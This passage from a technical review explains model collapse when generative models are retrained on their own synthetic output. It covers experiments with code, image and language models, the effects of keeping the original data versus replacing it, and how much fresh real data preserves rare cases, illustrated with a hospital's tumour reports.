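Programs are easier to check than medical reports because a computer can run them. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four code models on their own programs for five rounds, using 5,000 programs per round. They compared no filtering with several filters. One kept only programs that compiled, meaning Python could parse them. Another had the model score its own programs as good or bad and kept the top quarter. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a standard set of 164 short programming tasks.

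| Model (parameters) | Before | Round 1, no filter | Round 5, no filter | Round 5, must compile | Round 5, self-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 17.1 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4 | 16.5 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7 | 18.3 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 15.9 |

Every model got worse under every filter. Without filtering, three of the four models had between 64% and 81% of their total decline in the first round, which looks more like a one-time drop than errors building up over generations. Tuning on any narrow set of programs might have caused part of that early drop. Song and colleagues didn't tune the same models on human-written programs for comparison, so it's impossible to say how much of the decline came from the code being synthetic.

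Performance fell most on difficult problems. After one unfiltered round, Qwen2.5-Coder kept 70% of its original HumanEval+ score but only 14% of its score on LiveCodeBench, which uses harder problems from programming competitions. By round five it solved none of the LiveCodeBench problems. Difficult problems aren't necessarily rare, but an average over mostly easy tasks would hide this loss in the same way. Training loss, which falls as a model fits its training data better, was also misleading. StarCoder2's loss halved between the first and fifth unfiltered rounds even though the model solved fewer problems.

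Compiling is a weak check because a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. With the filter, almost 90% of a sample of SantaCoder's programs either ran or failed only because a library was missing. That was a higher share than without the filter, but only about 12% ran cleanly. StarCoder2's final score was lower with this filter than with no filter.

Song and colleagues argue that a model reviewing its own programs eventually approves whatever it tends to write. If the model produces a program with probability p and the reviewer accepts it with probability r, the next training set contains programs in proportion to p × r. When r is the same for everything the model tends to write, the result is the same as with no review. The math is correct, but the experiment doesn't clearly show this happening. Self-scoring gave the best final HumanEval+ result for three of the four models,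 though its lead over no filtering was only 3, 5 and 13 problems. On another benchmark, MBPP+, it did worse than no filtering for three of the four.

Song and colleagues also replaced 5% of the training programs with new, verified ones. The final score in that run was 18% of the original, compared with 25% for the same kind of filter without the new programs. This small amount of fresh data didn't help, but a single comparison isn't enough to show that it did harm.

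### From new images to copies

Image generators can also lose the ability to make anything new. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a small diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step. They trained the first generation on up to 32,768 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten categories. They trained each later generation from scratch, using only the previous generation's pictures. For each generated picture, they measured the distance to the most similar picture in that generation's training set. A smaller average distance means the model is copying its training pictures more closely.

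With the largest training set, the first models produced new pictures, but after several generations, later models could only copy. The average distance fell almost exponentially, and faster with smaller sets. With 1,024 pictures, the model copied from the start.

The number of training pictures never changed, but the pictures became more alike and gathered into tight clusters. The next model therefore had less to learn and could memorise them more easily. Shi and colleagues estimated the entropy of each training set from the distances between neighbouring pictures. This estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the copying measure. Variance was a much poorer guide to copying, and the clusters still covered roughly the same range. Someone watching for variance to shrink, as it did in the bell-curve example, could therefore miss the problem.

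Once a model only copies, it loses pictures by chance, much like the perfect copier in the hospital example. In the smallest sets, Shi and colleagues saw duplicates build up and parts of the original collection disappear, while the remaining pictures looked about as good as before.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that low entropy causes copying, but the researchers also tested a remedy. They generated twice as many pictures as they needed and selected ones that were very different from each other. This slowed both the move toward copying and the loss of image quality. The result supports their explanation, though they say they don't yet know why entropy falls. Runs that kept old pictures also moved toward copying, but they lasted fewer than ten generations, too few to show whether the trend would have levelled off.

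### How the experiments differ from ordinary training

All these models are small. The largest has 8 billion parameters, and the diffusion model has only 16 million. Most of the language experiments also fine-tuned a model already trained on a large amount of human text instead of training one from scratch. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily have shown collapse in larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. Fine-tuning may understate the damage, because each new model can start with knowledge from its original training. It may also overstate the damage, because a few thousand similar documents can quickly narrow a model's output, whether people or models wrote them.

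The decoding methods make the language results especially hard to generalise. OPT-125m and the X-ray model used beam search, while GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B sampled at low temperatures with cut-offs. All these methods make rare outputs rarer, even without retraining. People also use low temperatures and cut-offs in practice, so the experiments aren't unrealistic in that. But GPT-2 wrote its radiology reports from the same short prompt every time, whereas people ask chatbots about many different things and edit or discard some of the answers before publishing them.

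The biggest difference is that the main runs replaced all the training data with synthetic data in every generation.

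## Does keeping the original data prevent the loss?

When developers train a new model, they can keep the original data and add each generation's synthetic examples to it, which researchers call accumulation. If every batch is the same size, the original data make up half of the total after one round and a tenth after nine. In most experiments and proofs, keeping the original data stops the average error from growing without limit. It is less clear whether this also preserves the rare cases, partly because few of these studies measured them.

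### Stories, molecules and faces

The best-known test of accumulation is *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small language models on TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch, either on the newest stories alone (replacement) or on the original stories plus all the generated ones (accumulation).

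The table shows each model's loss on stories kept out of training. Lower loss is better. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.7 doubles the perplexity.

| Model | 1st model | 4th, accumulation | 4th, replacement | 10th, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters) | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
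| Same, one fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| Same fifth, three passes in training | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | not run |
| Llama 2 (125 million parameters) | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Replacing the original data with synthetic data made every model worse, and far worse at a low temperature. Adding synthetic data to the originals made every model slightly better, but the fourth of these models trained on four times as much text as the first, and so for four times as many steps. With a fifth of the stories, three passes over the originals gave a lower loss (1.99) than one pass over the originals plus three synthetic sets (2.28), so repeating the original stories helped more than adding synthetic ones.

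The original data also made this an easy test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote that data for kindergarten-age readers, so it had far fewer rare cases to lose than ordinary human writing.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues got similar results with GeoDiff, a diffusion model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. They started with 40,000 shapes and retrained the model for eight rounds. Its loss stayed roughly constant when they accumulated data but rose when they replaced old data with new, mostly in the first round of synthetic data.

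The results for faces were less reassuring. The researchers used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers, in this case 128, and rebuilds the picture from them. It makes a new face by starting from random numbers. When generated faces replaced the earlier data, the models ended up drawing a single face. When generated faces were added to the earlier data, the models still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but the test error rose slowly and the faces became less varied. The new faces no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

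The same model had almost stopped producing rare features such as glasses and hats, but it could still rebuild a photograph of someone wearing them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that these features had shrunk to a small region of the model's space of codes, so codes picked at random seldom produced them.

They also mention an earlier experiment by other researchers in which models got worse quickly even though earlier data was kept. By their reading, this happened only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the existing collection contained.

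### Why the error stops growing

Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Suppose a hospital predicts the width of a patient's heart from ten measurements, such as age and height, by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding the results. It has data on 111 patients. Even with perfect weights, real widths would differ from the predictions by random noise with variance σ².

The hospital estimates the weights from noisy data, so its predictions have extra error. With d measurements and T patients, the expected extra squared error is σ² × d/(T − d − 1). For the hospital, this is σ² × 10/100, or 10% of the noise variance.

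The model then predicts widths for the same 111 patients and adds new random noise, and the next model learns from these synthetic widths. When each new set of widths replaces the last, every generation keeps all the earlier error and adds another 10%, so the total after n generations is n times the original error.

When data accumulates, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data. Its noise moves the weights only 1/i as far, so its contribution to the squared error is 1/i² as large. The total squared error is the first batch's contribution multiplied by the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations there are.

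Gerstgrasser and colleagues also examined a case where the old data are discarded each time, but the newest model writes a larger batch to match the size the accumulated data would have had. The terms then shrink only as 1/i, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. The table shows the three formulas applied to the hospital.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing batches | Accumulation |
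|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 29% | 15.5% |
| 100 | 1,000% | 52% | 16.3% |
| Limit | none | none | 16.4% |

The three methods ranked in the same order for the language models. At the fourth model, GPT-2's loss was 1.74 with accumulation, 2.18 with replacement by growing batches, and 2.39 with ordinary replacement, so the extra data only partly made up for discarding the originals.

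*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) found the same constant when estimating the average of almost any distribution. If no new real data arrive, the squared error ends up about 64% higher than if the learner ignored the synthetic data. Accumulation bounds the error in this setting, but the synthetic data add nothing useful.

The regression also leaves out the problem of rare cases, because the ten measurements come from the same real patients in every generation and only the heart widths are synthetic. An unusual patient stays in the data even under replacement, so the bound doesn't show whether accumulation would keep the tumour in the hospital's reports.

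### What accumulation does for the tumour

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example of perfect copying starts with 1,000 reports, one of which mentions the tumour. It keeps every report, and each new model adds 1,000 more. The first synthetic batch has a 37% chance of missing the tumour. If it does, the tumour's frequency falls to 1 in 2,000, and the second batch has a 61% chance of missing it. The chance that ten batches in a row miss it is about 5%. When each batch replaced the previous data, the chance of losing the tumour within ten generations was 84%.

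Even in the unlucky 5% of runs, the next model can still learn from the original report. A drop to zero is no longer permanent, because the archive always contains at least one copy. The average frequency stays at 1 in 1,000.

This protection is weaker if the hospital can't train each model on all its data. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, studied this case, in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. After ten batches without the tumour, its one report is among 11,000. A random training set of 1,000 has a 9% chance of including that report, so most new models would be trained without it even though nobody had deleted it.

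Kazdan and colleagues tested the fixed budget in five settings, including bell curves and language models. Average loss rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and usually levelled off. They describe the decline as "slow and gradual rather than explosive". How often a rare case was missing from the sample can't be determined from average loss.

They also tested full accumulation in the three settings that Shumailov and colleagues used to demonstrate collapse. For a bell curve with n measurements per generation, they proved that the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its original value. With 100 measurements, that is 98.4%, whereas under replacement the typical variance halves in about 69 generations. The mean's expected squared error settles at 1.6% of the original variance, up from 1% after the first fit to real data. For large samples,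 the ratio of the final error to the first approaches π²/6, as in the regression.

The second setting was kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each data point and adds up the bumps. Synthetic points sometimes reduced the error by filling gaps between the real ones. With the simplest choice of bump width, the error grew even when data accumulated, though very slowly.

In the third setting, they tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of answers to instructions. The loss again rose under replacement and stayed under control with accumulation. So the result isn't limited to tiny models, although these models were tuned rather than trained from scratch.

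In a separate experiment, Kazdan and colleagues tuned the smallest model on different mixes of real and synthetic data. Both the number of real examples and their share of the total affected the model's loss. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,024 synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it.

### When keeping the data isn't enough

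Accumulation doesn't work for every possible model. *When Models Don't Collapse*, a 2025 conference paper by Barzilai and Shamir, gives conditions under which it works for maximum-likelihood fitting, which chooses the settings that make the training data most probable. The conditions are, roughly, that small changes in the settings cause only small changes in the model's distribution, and that each batch is large enough. Then, with high probability, every model stays close to the truth. The required batch size grows only slowly with the number of generations. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the batch size, even as the share of real data approaches zero.

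They then built examples without this smoothness. In one, all the real data lie between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly but gives a tiny probability to a region between 2 and 3. When it generates n samples, the chance that at least one lands there is fixed, however large n is. If one does, this family of models can place a very tall, narrow spike on that false sample, which makes the training data as a whole more probable. The second model therefore moves a substantial share of its probability to the spike, even though all the original data are still in the training set.

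Barzilai and Shamir call their examples artificial and expect real neural networks to meet the smoothness conditions at least approximately. The examples show that keeping the original data does not always prevent collapse, but they give little reason to expect sudden failure in practice.

The paper's reassuring result doesn't rule out the loss of rare cases. It measures the distance between two distributions by total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. Removing a tumour that appears in 1 of every 1,000 reports changes this distance by only 0.1 percentage points. With a batch of 1,000 reports, 1/√n is about 3 percentage points, so the tumour could disappear from the reports without violating a guarantee of that size.

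A learner may also not know which data are real. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) analysed this problem as a game in *Language Generation with Replay*. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals valid examples one at a time. The learner wins if, after some point, everything it produces is valid and new. In the "replay" version, the adversary may also show the learner's own earlier outputs without labelling them.

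Suppose the secret language is either all positive whole numbers or every whole number up to some positive limit, including zero and the negatives. The adversary shows 1 to 5, and the learner answers 6. If the next example is 6, the learner can't tell whether 6 is in the language or is only its own answer being replayed. Racca and colleagues prove that, with replay, no learner can guarantee success on this collection of languages after a fixed number of different examples, even if that number may depend on the language. Such a guarantee is possible without replay.

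Replay is harmless in other versions of the game. If a known number of real examples is enough for every language in the collection, the learner can repeat the first example until it has seen that many. If the adversary must eventually show every valid example, the learner can succeed with any collection that can be written as a numbered list. It never produces certain telltale strings, so any that appear must be real. But for some larger collections, a single replayed example can make success impossible.

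Racca and colleagues compare these strategies to watermarking, data cleaning and output filtering. The hospital's equivalent would be to record which reports a model wrote. But in the theory, a learner only has to produce valid new examples to win the game, so it can ignore most of the language, including rare cases.

### One graph, two conclusions

Much of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "collapse". Alemohammad and colleagues tested accumulation in part of one experiment, with an image generator trained on faces. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the gap between the statistics of generated and real images, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the graph and concluded that accumulation avoids collapse.

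Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different definitions of collapse. The first group counted any increase in error as collapse, while the second counted only error that grows without limit. Schaeffer's group found eight definitions in 28 papers and applied each to the regression example. Several of its members also worked on the accumulation papers, so they are participants in the dispute, but their classification is easy to check.

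| Meaning of "collapse" | Regression with accumulation | Regression with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | No | Yes |
| Average error rises at all | Yes | Yes |
| Average error grows without limit | No | Yes |
| Variance shrinks toward zero | No | No |
| Extra data improve the model at a different rate | Yes | Yes |
| Major groups of cases vanish or merge | No | No |
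| Rare cases vanish | No | No |
| Invented cases appear | No | No |

The replacement column has a "no" for rare cases because the regression reuses the real patients. This is not evidence that replacement is safe for rare cases.

### Is replacement realistic?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming experiments don't resemble the way companies train their main models. Older data remains available after a model is trained, and developers have used more data for each new model. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. Synthetic text accumulates alongside the older human text and any new human writing, and developers keep improving their filters. Under these conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or grow without limit.

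This is a strong argument against the prediction that future models will become useless. But they don't extend it to the tail. They write that "real tail data and modes will be lost", though they don't know how much or how quickly. To their knowledge, nobody had connected the definitions that use something other than average error to the different ways of handling old data. The main evidence for accumulating data is therefore about average error.

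Replacing the original data can still be realistic on a smaller scale. A company might tune a specialised model on another model's answers without using the original human examples. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that readers may care about settings other than the initial training of large models.

### What a bounded average can hide

As with the radiology reports that were 25% real, average loss is a very insensitive measure when the training data include the originals. If the fourth model learned the accumulated stories perfectly, its loss on real stories of 200 tokens would be at most 0.007 per token higher than that of a model of the original stories alone. For the hundredth model, the limit would be only 0.023.

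These limits would hold even if every synthetic story were the same sentence repeated. The loss would look excellent while 99 of every 100 stories the model wrote were copies of that sentence. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' sample stories were nothing like this extreme case, but their results at temperature 0.3 suggest a similar problem. Models trained only on stories generated at that temperature reached a loss of 5.82, while the loss with accumulation was 1.75, almost the same as at the normal temperature. The original data had kept the loss low, so the loss was a poor measure of how narrow the new stories were.

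Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that there is still reason for concern. They accept that the worst rises in loss often come from experiments that unrealistically replace the original data. But they worry that models will remain fluent while becoming "increasingly blind to the long tail of human diversity", which they think would harm languages and communities with little data the most.

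Simple arithmetic supports part of their argument. If models add ten million documents to a language that has a billion human ones, 99% of the total is still human. If the language has only one million human documents, the same addition reduces the human share to 9%, even though no human documents were deleted. Their paper is mainly an argument rather than a report of new measurements, and they acknowledge that the real situation may be better than the small experiments suggest.

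Filtering may reduce the loss, but it can also remove rare cases. Kazdan and colleagues consider their own tests pessimistic because developers usually filter out low-quality text and their experiments did not. Jarvis and colleagues warn that systems for detecting AI text may misjudge unusual human writing and discard it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* proves that if each round keeps only the synthetic data closest to a fixed target, the variance of the whole collection shrinks toward zero, even though the original data remain in it.

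For example, suppose a filter keeps the synthetic heart widths closest to the average, so that each new batch has half the variance of the existing collection. If each batch replaced the collection, the variance would fall to 0.2% of the original after nine rounds. If each batch were added to the collection instead, the variance would fall more slowly, to about 35% after nine rounds and 11% after 99. A bell curve fitted to this larger collection after nine rounds would produce a heart at least three original standard deviations above the average about once in 4.6 million samples, instead of once in 740. The archive would still contain the scans of real enlarged hearts, but the model would hardly ever produce one.

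Xie and Hu recommend permanently keeping a set of real human data and recording the origin of every synthetic addition. They also suggest giving rare cases extra weight in training and monitoring those cases directly to adjust the share of synthetic data. The hospital would then include the tumour report in every training set instead of relying on a random sample to include it. But an archive can preserve only the cases it contains, and a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the first 1,000 reports.

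## How much fresh data is enough?

If the hospital's archive contains no reports of the tumour, only new patients can supply one. How many new reports the hospital needs depends on what it wants to preserve. Two results that seem to conflict concern different quantities, neither of which is the frequency of a rare case. In one, a single real example per generation prevents collapse, however many synthetic examples surround it. In the other, a training set that is only 1% synthetic can stop a model from improving.

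### One real example per generation

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, studied exponential families, a large class of simple models that includes bell curves, coin tosses and tables of category frequencies. They fit each new model to M samples from the previous model plus m samples from an outside source, such as the real world. With no outside samples, the models end up in an absorbing state, which they cannot leave, like the hospital's perfect copier. With one outside sample per generation, the models in their examples kept some variety indefinitely, even when M was very large.

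The procedure draws a new outside sample in every generation, so 1,000 generations use 1,000 real samples. One simulation instead added the same fixed sample every time. Each sample in that simulation consisted of ten yes-or-no values, and the repeated one had two of one kind and eight of the other, so neither kind could disappear. If the hospital kept adding the same normal report, reports of the tumour could still disappear.

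Jangjoo and colleagues also worked out the long-run probability that a model has each possible setting θ. When the fitting uses maximum likelihood, this probability is proportional to exp(−2m × D), where m is the number of real examples per generation and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities match the real ones. It does not depend on M, the number of synthetic samples. The formula has the same form as the likelihood of θ after 2m real observations, so a model that gets one real example per generation ends up about as uncertain as one fitted to two real examples in total. Such a model has not collapsed, but it contains very little information about the world.

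A prior, meaning a preference for some settings over others that is built into the fitting, can sometimes prevent collapse too. One example is a penalty on extreme values. But if no real data arrive, the long-run distribution depends only on the prior, so the model reflects its designers' assumptions and retains nothing from the original data. In a model of counts, the average fell to zero despite the prior, while one real sample per generation prevented this.

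### What a fresh share preserves

The long-run effect of fresh data is easiest to calculate for the perfect copier. Suppose that each of the M reports in a training set has a probability α of being fresh, and otherwise comes from the previous model. Let V be the variety of the real reports, measured as the chance that two random ones differ. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, prove that the expected squared error of the model's frequencies, added up over all cases, follows

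R_t = V/M + (1 − 1/M) × (1 − α)² × R_(t−1).

The first term is new sampling noise, and the second is inherited error, which shrinks because only a share 1 − α of the data comes from the previous model. If α is small, the error settles near V/(1 + 2Mα). The expected variety is V minus this error, so the model keeps a fraction 2Mα/(1 + 2Mα) of the original variety. By the same reasoning, the frequency of a single rare case typically fluctuates by √(1/(p(1 + 2Mα))) as a fraction of its original frequency p.

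The table applies these formulas to a hospital that trains its model on 100,000 reports per generation, where the tumour appears in one of every 1,000 real reports. The figures are calculated, not measured in experiments. The last column also uses the long-run distribution from Jangjoo and colleagues.

| Fresh reports per generation | Fresh tumour reports expected | Variety kept | Typical fluctuation in the tumour's frequency | Generations with no tumour reports |
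|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 67% | 1,800% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 95% | 690% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 220% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.95% | 71% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 22% | almost none |

One fresh report per generation keeps two thirds of the variety, but the tumour is missing 98% of the time. When it does appear, it makes up about 4.5% of reports on average. With 1,000 fresh reports per generation, or 1% of the total, nearly all the variety survives and the tumour seldom disappears. But it is still less than half as common as it should be in about a quarter of generations, and more than twice as common as it should be in about 9%.

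The fluctuation depends on the number of fresh reports, so a percentage means little without the size of the dataset. Once there are more than a few fresh reports, the tumour's fluctuation is about 1/√(2f), where f is the number of fresh tumour reports per generation. If 1% of a million reports are fresh, they include ten tumour reports, and the fluctuation is 22%. If 1% of 10,000 reports are fresh, they include one tumour report every ten generations. The hospital could also seek out ten tumour patients instead of collecting 10,000 reports at random, as long as it recorded how common the tumour was.

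The number of fresh examples also matters when datasets grow. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that with any fixed fresh share, the error falls to zero if the datasets keep growing, however slowly. Xu and colleagues found that without fresh data, batches must grow somewhat faster than in proportion to the generation number just to keep the error under control. The error still goes to zero if the fresh share shrinks as 1/t while the dataset grows as t², where t is the generation number, so that the number of fresh examples grows in proportion to t.

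### When a little synthetic data stops progress

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. They asked whether the average error keeps falling as the dataset grows while the synthetic share stays the same.

Their main model is a regression like the one that predicts heart widths from ten measurements. The real widths follow the right weights plus noise with variance σ². The synthetic widths follow slightly wrong weights, and c² is the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions before any noise. With d measurements, n patients in total and a synthetic share s, the expected error for a large dataset is about

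σ² × d/n + s² × c².

The first part shrinks as the hospital adds patients, but the second doesn't. The fitted weights end up a fraction s of the way from the right weights to the wrong ones, so the squared error is s² times what it would be with the wrong weights alone.

Suppose the synthetic widths are poor enough that c² equals σ². With 1% synthetic data, the error can't fall below 0.01% of the noise variance, and sampling error is larger than that until the hospital has 100,000 patients. With 10%, the limit is 1% of the noise variance, and sampling error falls to that level at 1,000 patients. "Strong" collapse therefore means that more data of the same mixture can't remove the remaining error, which may be tiny.

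The result also depends on c² staying the same as the dataset grows. If the synthetic widths came from a model fitted to n₀ real patients, with no other flaws, c² would be about σ² × d/n₀ and would shrink as n₀ grew. Bakshi and Chakraborty can reach zero error with a fixed share of synthetic data because the models generating that data keep improving. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a source that stays equally wrong. More data reduce sampling noise but don't correct a low temperature or a cut-off that removes rare words, so this pessimistic assumption fits sources with those settings better.

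A hospital that adds one fresh report to every 99,999 synthetic ones avoids collapse as Jangjoo and colleagues define it, because some variety always survives. But its error never approaches zero, so it would count as strong collapse. A hospital with 99% real data would also count if the rest came from a permanently flawed source, even if its reports were excellent. Neither definition depends on whether the tumour still appears in the model's reports.

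Dohmatob and colleagues also studied model size, using a simplified neural network in which only the last layer learns. Larger networks did best when the synthetic data were close to real data, but medium-sized ones did best when the synthetic data were poor. Very small networks never did best. The theory predicts that larger models generally suffer more from poor synthetic data. Once a model has more adjustable settings than training examples, making it larger can instead reduce the damage, but never eliminates it.

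The researchers tested this with GPT-2 models of 12, 18 and 24 layers, trained only on synthetic children's stories. The larger models had lower loss than the smaller ones when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but higher loss when trained on more than about 30 billion. In a separate test that mixed real and synthetic stories, even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected a plateau eventually, but the language experiment did not go far enough to show one.

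### How a missing tail flattens the curve

Developers plan large models around scaling laws, which describe how error falls as the amount of data, the model or the computing power grows. *A Tale of Tails* shows how the loss of rare cases changes these laws. The paper starts with a learner that answers a case correctly if it has seen that case at least once and fails otherwise. The frequency of the i-th most common case is proportional to 1/i^β. For β = 1.5, the error on real cases falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of real training examples. The learner therefore needs eight times as much data to halve its error.

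Suppose a generator produces only the 1,000 most common cases. The learner improves at nearly the normal rate until it has about 32,000 (1,000^1.5) synthetic examples. Beyond that, it mostly sees cases it already handles, so its error levels off. The remaining error comes from the rarer cases the generator never produces, and is proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of cases the generator covers. Halving this error would require a generator that covers four times as many cases.

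A small share of real data eventually ends the plateau. If a share π of the examples is real, the error starts falling again after about k^β/π examples. For a 1% share, that is 3.2 million examples, 32,000 of them real. From then on, the error falls as if the model had trained only on the real examples. A developer who tested the mixture too early would see almost no benefit from the real data and might stop paying for it. When real data are very scarce, synthetic examples can still help before the plateau, because they cover common cases that the real sample has missed.

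Which real data the developer buys also matters. *A Tale of Tails* concludes that tail data are "worthless" unless they start almost exactly where the generator's coverage ends. This is true of the scaling rate, because any proportional gap in coverage leaves a plateau. But data that start later could still be valuable, to a hospital for example, because they could make the plateau much lower. If the generator covers the first 1,000 cases and the new data cover everything from case 2,000 onward, the remaining error falls by about 71% for β = 1.5.

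These results assume that each case has one right answer. Ordinary text usually has many possible continuations, so synthetic text can distort their probabilities as well as omit some. The mixture then differs from real text however large it gets, which puts a lower limit on the error. The researchers say that the plateau and recovery can appear only in a weaker form, as an S-shaped curve.

They found both patterns in neural networks. One network learned to calculate the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When it trained only on another model's answers, it failed to learn some divisors that it had learned from the original data. When it trained on a mixture of those answers and the original data, its error levelled off and later fell again.

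Researchers tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages and had it rewrite the last quarter of each one. Extra data became less useful with each synthetic generation. Mixing in a random 2% of the original data in every generation prevented much of this decline. Here, 2% is about 44,000 passages, so the result doesn't show that 2% would be enough for a small dataset.

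### Is there a safe percentage?

Bertrand and colleagues give a threshold in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023). They study models that train in every generation on a fixed set of real data plus new synthetic data, and they ask whether small errors shrink from one generation to the next. They prove that errors do shrink if

λ × (1 + Lε/a) < 1/2.

Here λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, and ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best model the chosen type of network can represent. L and a describe the shape of the training objective near that best model. If the network can represent the real distribution perfectly, ε is zero and λ must be below 1/2. A hospital with 10,000 real reports could then add just under 5,000 synthetic ones, so more than two thirds of its data would be real. The required share of real data rises as ε increases.

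Two thirds is close to the 50–75% that the radiology researchers suggested for medical models, but it isn't a minimum. Meeting the condition guarantees stability, but training can be stable without meeting it. For the perfect copier, each generation multiplies the inherited error by the synthetic share, so any real share makes the error shrink. The theorem also requires the first model to be good, and it covers only stability around the best available model, which may itself be bad at recognising the tumour.

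*A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu et al., 2025) introduces "recursive stability". Roughly, a training process is recursively stable if changing one training example makes little difference to the model's loss, even after several generations. The paper relates the error that builds up to this property and to the share of real data. For transformers that learn a task from examples in their prompt, it finds that a constant share of real data is enough.

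Xie and Hu conclude in their review that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, and that adding a small set of real images in every round reduces the damage in diffusion models. There is no good evidence for a single safe percentage. The published thresholds mostly concern overall error or stability, so a developer who cares about a rare case also has to count the examples of that case.

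### Giving real data more weight

Developers can make real examples count for more in training. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) analysed this for a company that can't keep its older real data, perhaps because of a privacy law. Each round, the company collects n new real examples and combines them with m synthetic ones from its latest model. It gives the real batch as a whole a weight of w in the fit, and the synthetic batch a weight of 1 − w.

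If k is the ratio n/m, the long-run error is

(w² + (1 − w)² × k)/(2w − w²)

times the error from using only the latest real batch. The best constant weight is (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2. For equal amounts of real and synthetic data, this is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The same formula holds for bell curves and a wide range of regressions, and approximately for frequencies when the batches are large. In each case, the best weight equals the error that remains:

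| Real : synthetic | Weight on real data, simple mixing | Best weight on real data | Error, simple mixing | Error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 61.8% | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| 1 : 10 | 9.1% | 27.0% | 52.4% | 27.0% |
| 1 : 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 50.2% | 9.5% |

The errors are percentages of the error from using the latest real batch alone. Synthetic data help here because they carry information from earlier real batches that the company has deleted. For the hospital with 1,000 fresh reports and 100,000 synthetic ones, the best weight would cut the tumour's typical fluctuation from 71% to about 31%. Keeping the fresh reports from ten generations, with no synthetic data, would do about as well, and keeping more would do better.

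For bell curves, the weight on real data must also stay above about 1/m, roughly the weight of one synthetic example, or the expected squared error of the estimated variance becomes infinite. This can happen even when some variety survives, so preventing total collapse doesn't guarantee a useful estimate.

The benefit depends on the synthetic data coming from a model that copies without bias. Dohmatob and colleagues found that if the source stays wrong, the best weight on synthetic data approaches zero as the dataset grows. They also tested a scheme that repeatedly mixes real data with synthetic data from the latest model. With half the data real, it did worse than training on the real half alone. He, Xu and Cheng's formula predicts the opposite, an error of 66.7%, and so does Dohmatob and colleagues' own formula for the scheme. The results may differ from the predictions because both formulas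 treat the real data as new in every round. Synthetic data can't add information if the same real examples are reused each time.

Weighting also requires developers to know which examples are real. They could instead use a detector to remove suspected synthetic text, but this would raise the percentage of fresh reports without adding any, and any real reports it removed by mistake would reduce their number. For the perfect copier with a 1% fresh share, even a flawless detector would increase the typical fluctuation in the tumour's frequency from 71% to 100%, because the synthetic reports it removes preserve information from earlier patients. A detector would be more useful against a biased source.

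### Predicting the loss of a rare case

Real neural networks copy imperfectly, so a developer would ideally test the particular model they plan to use. But running many chains of retraining for every possible amount of fresh data is expensive. Zhang and colleagues, who tracked the loss of typical bags from generated clothing pictures, developed a way to predict such losses from single rounds of training.

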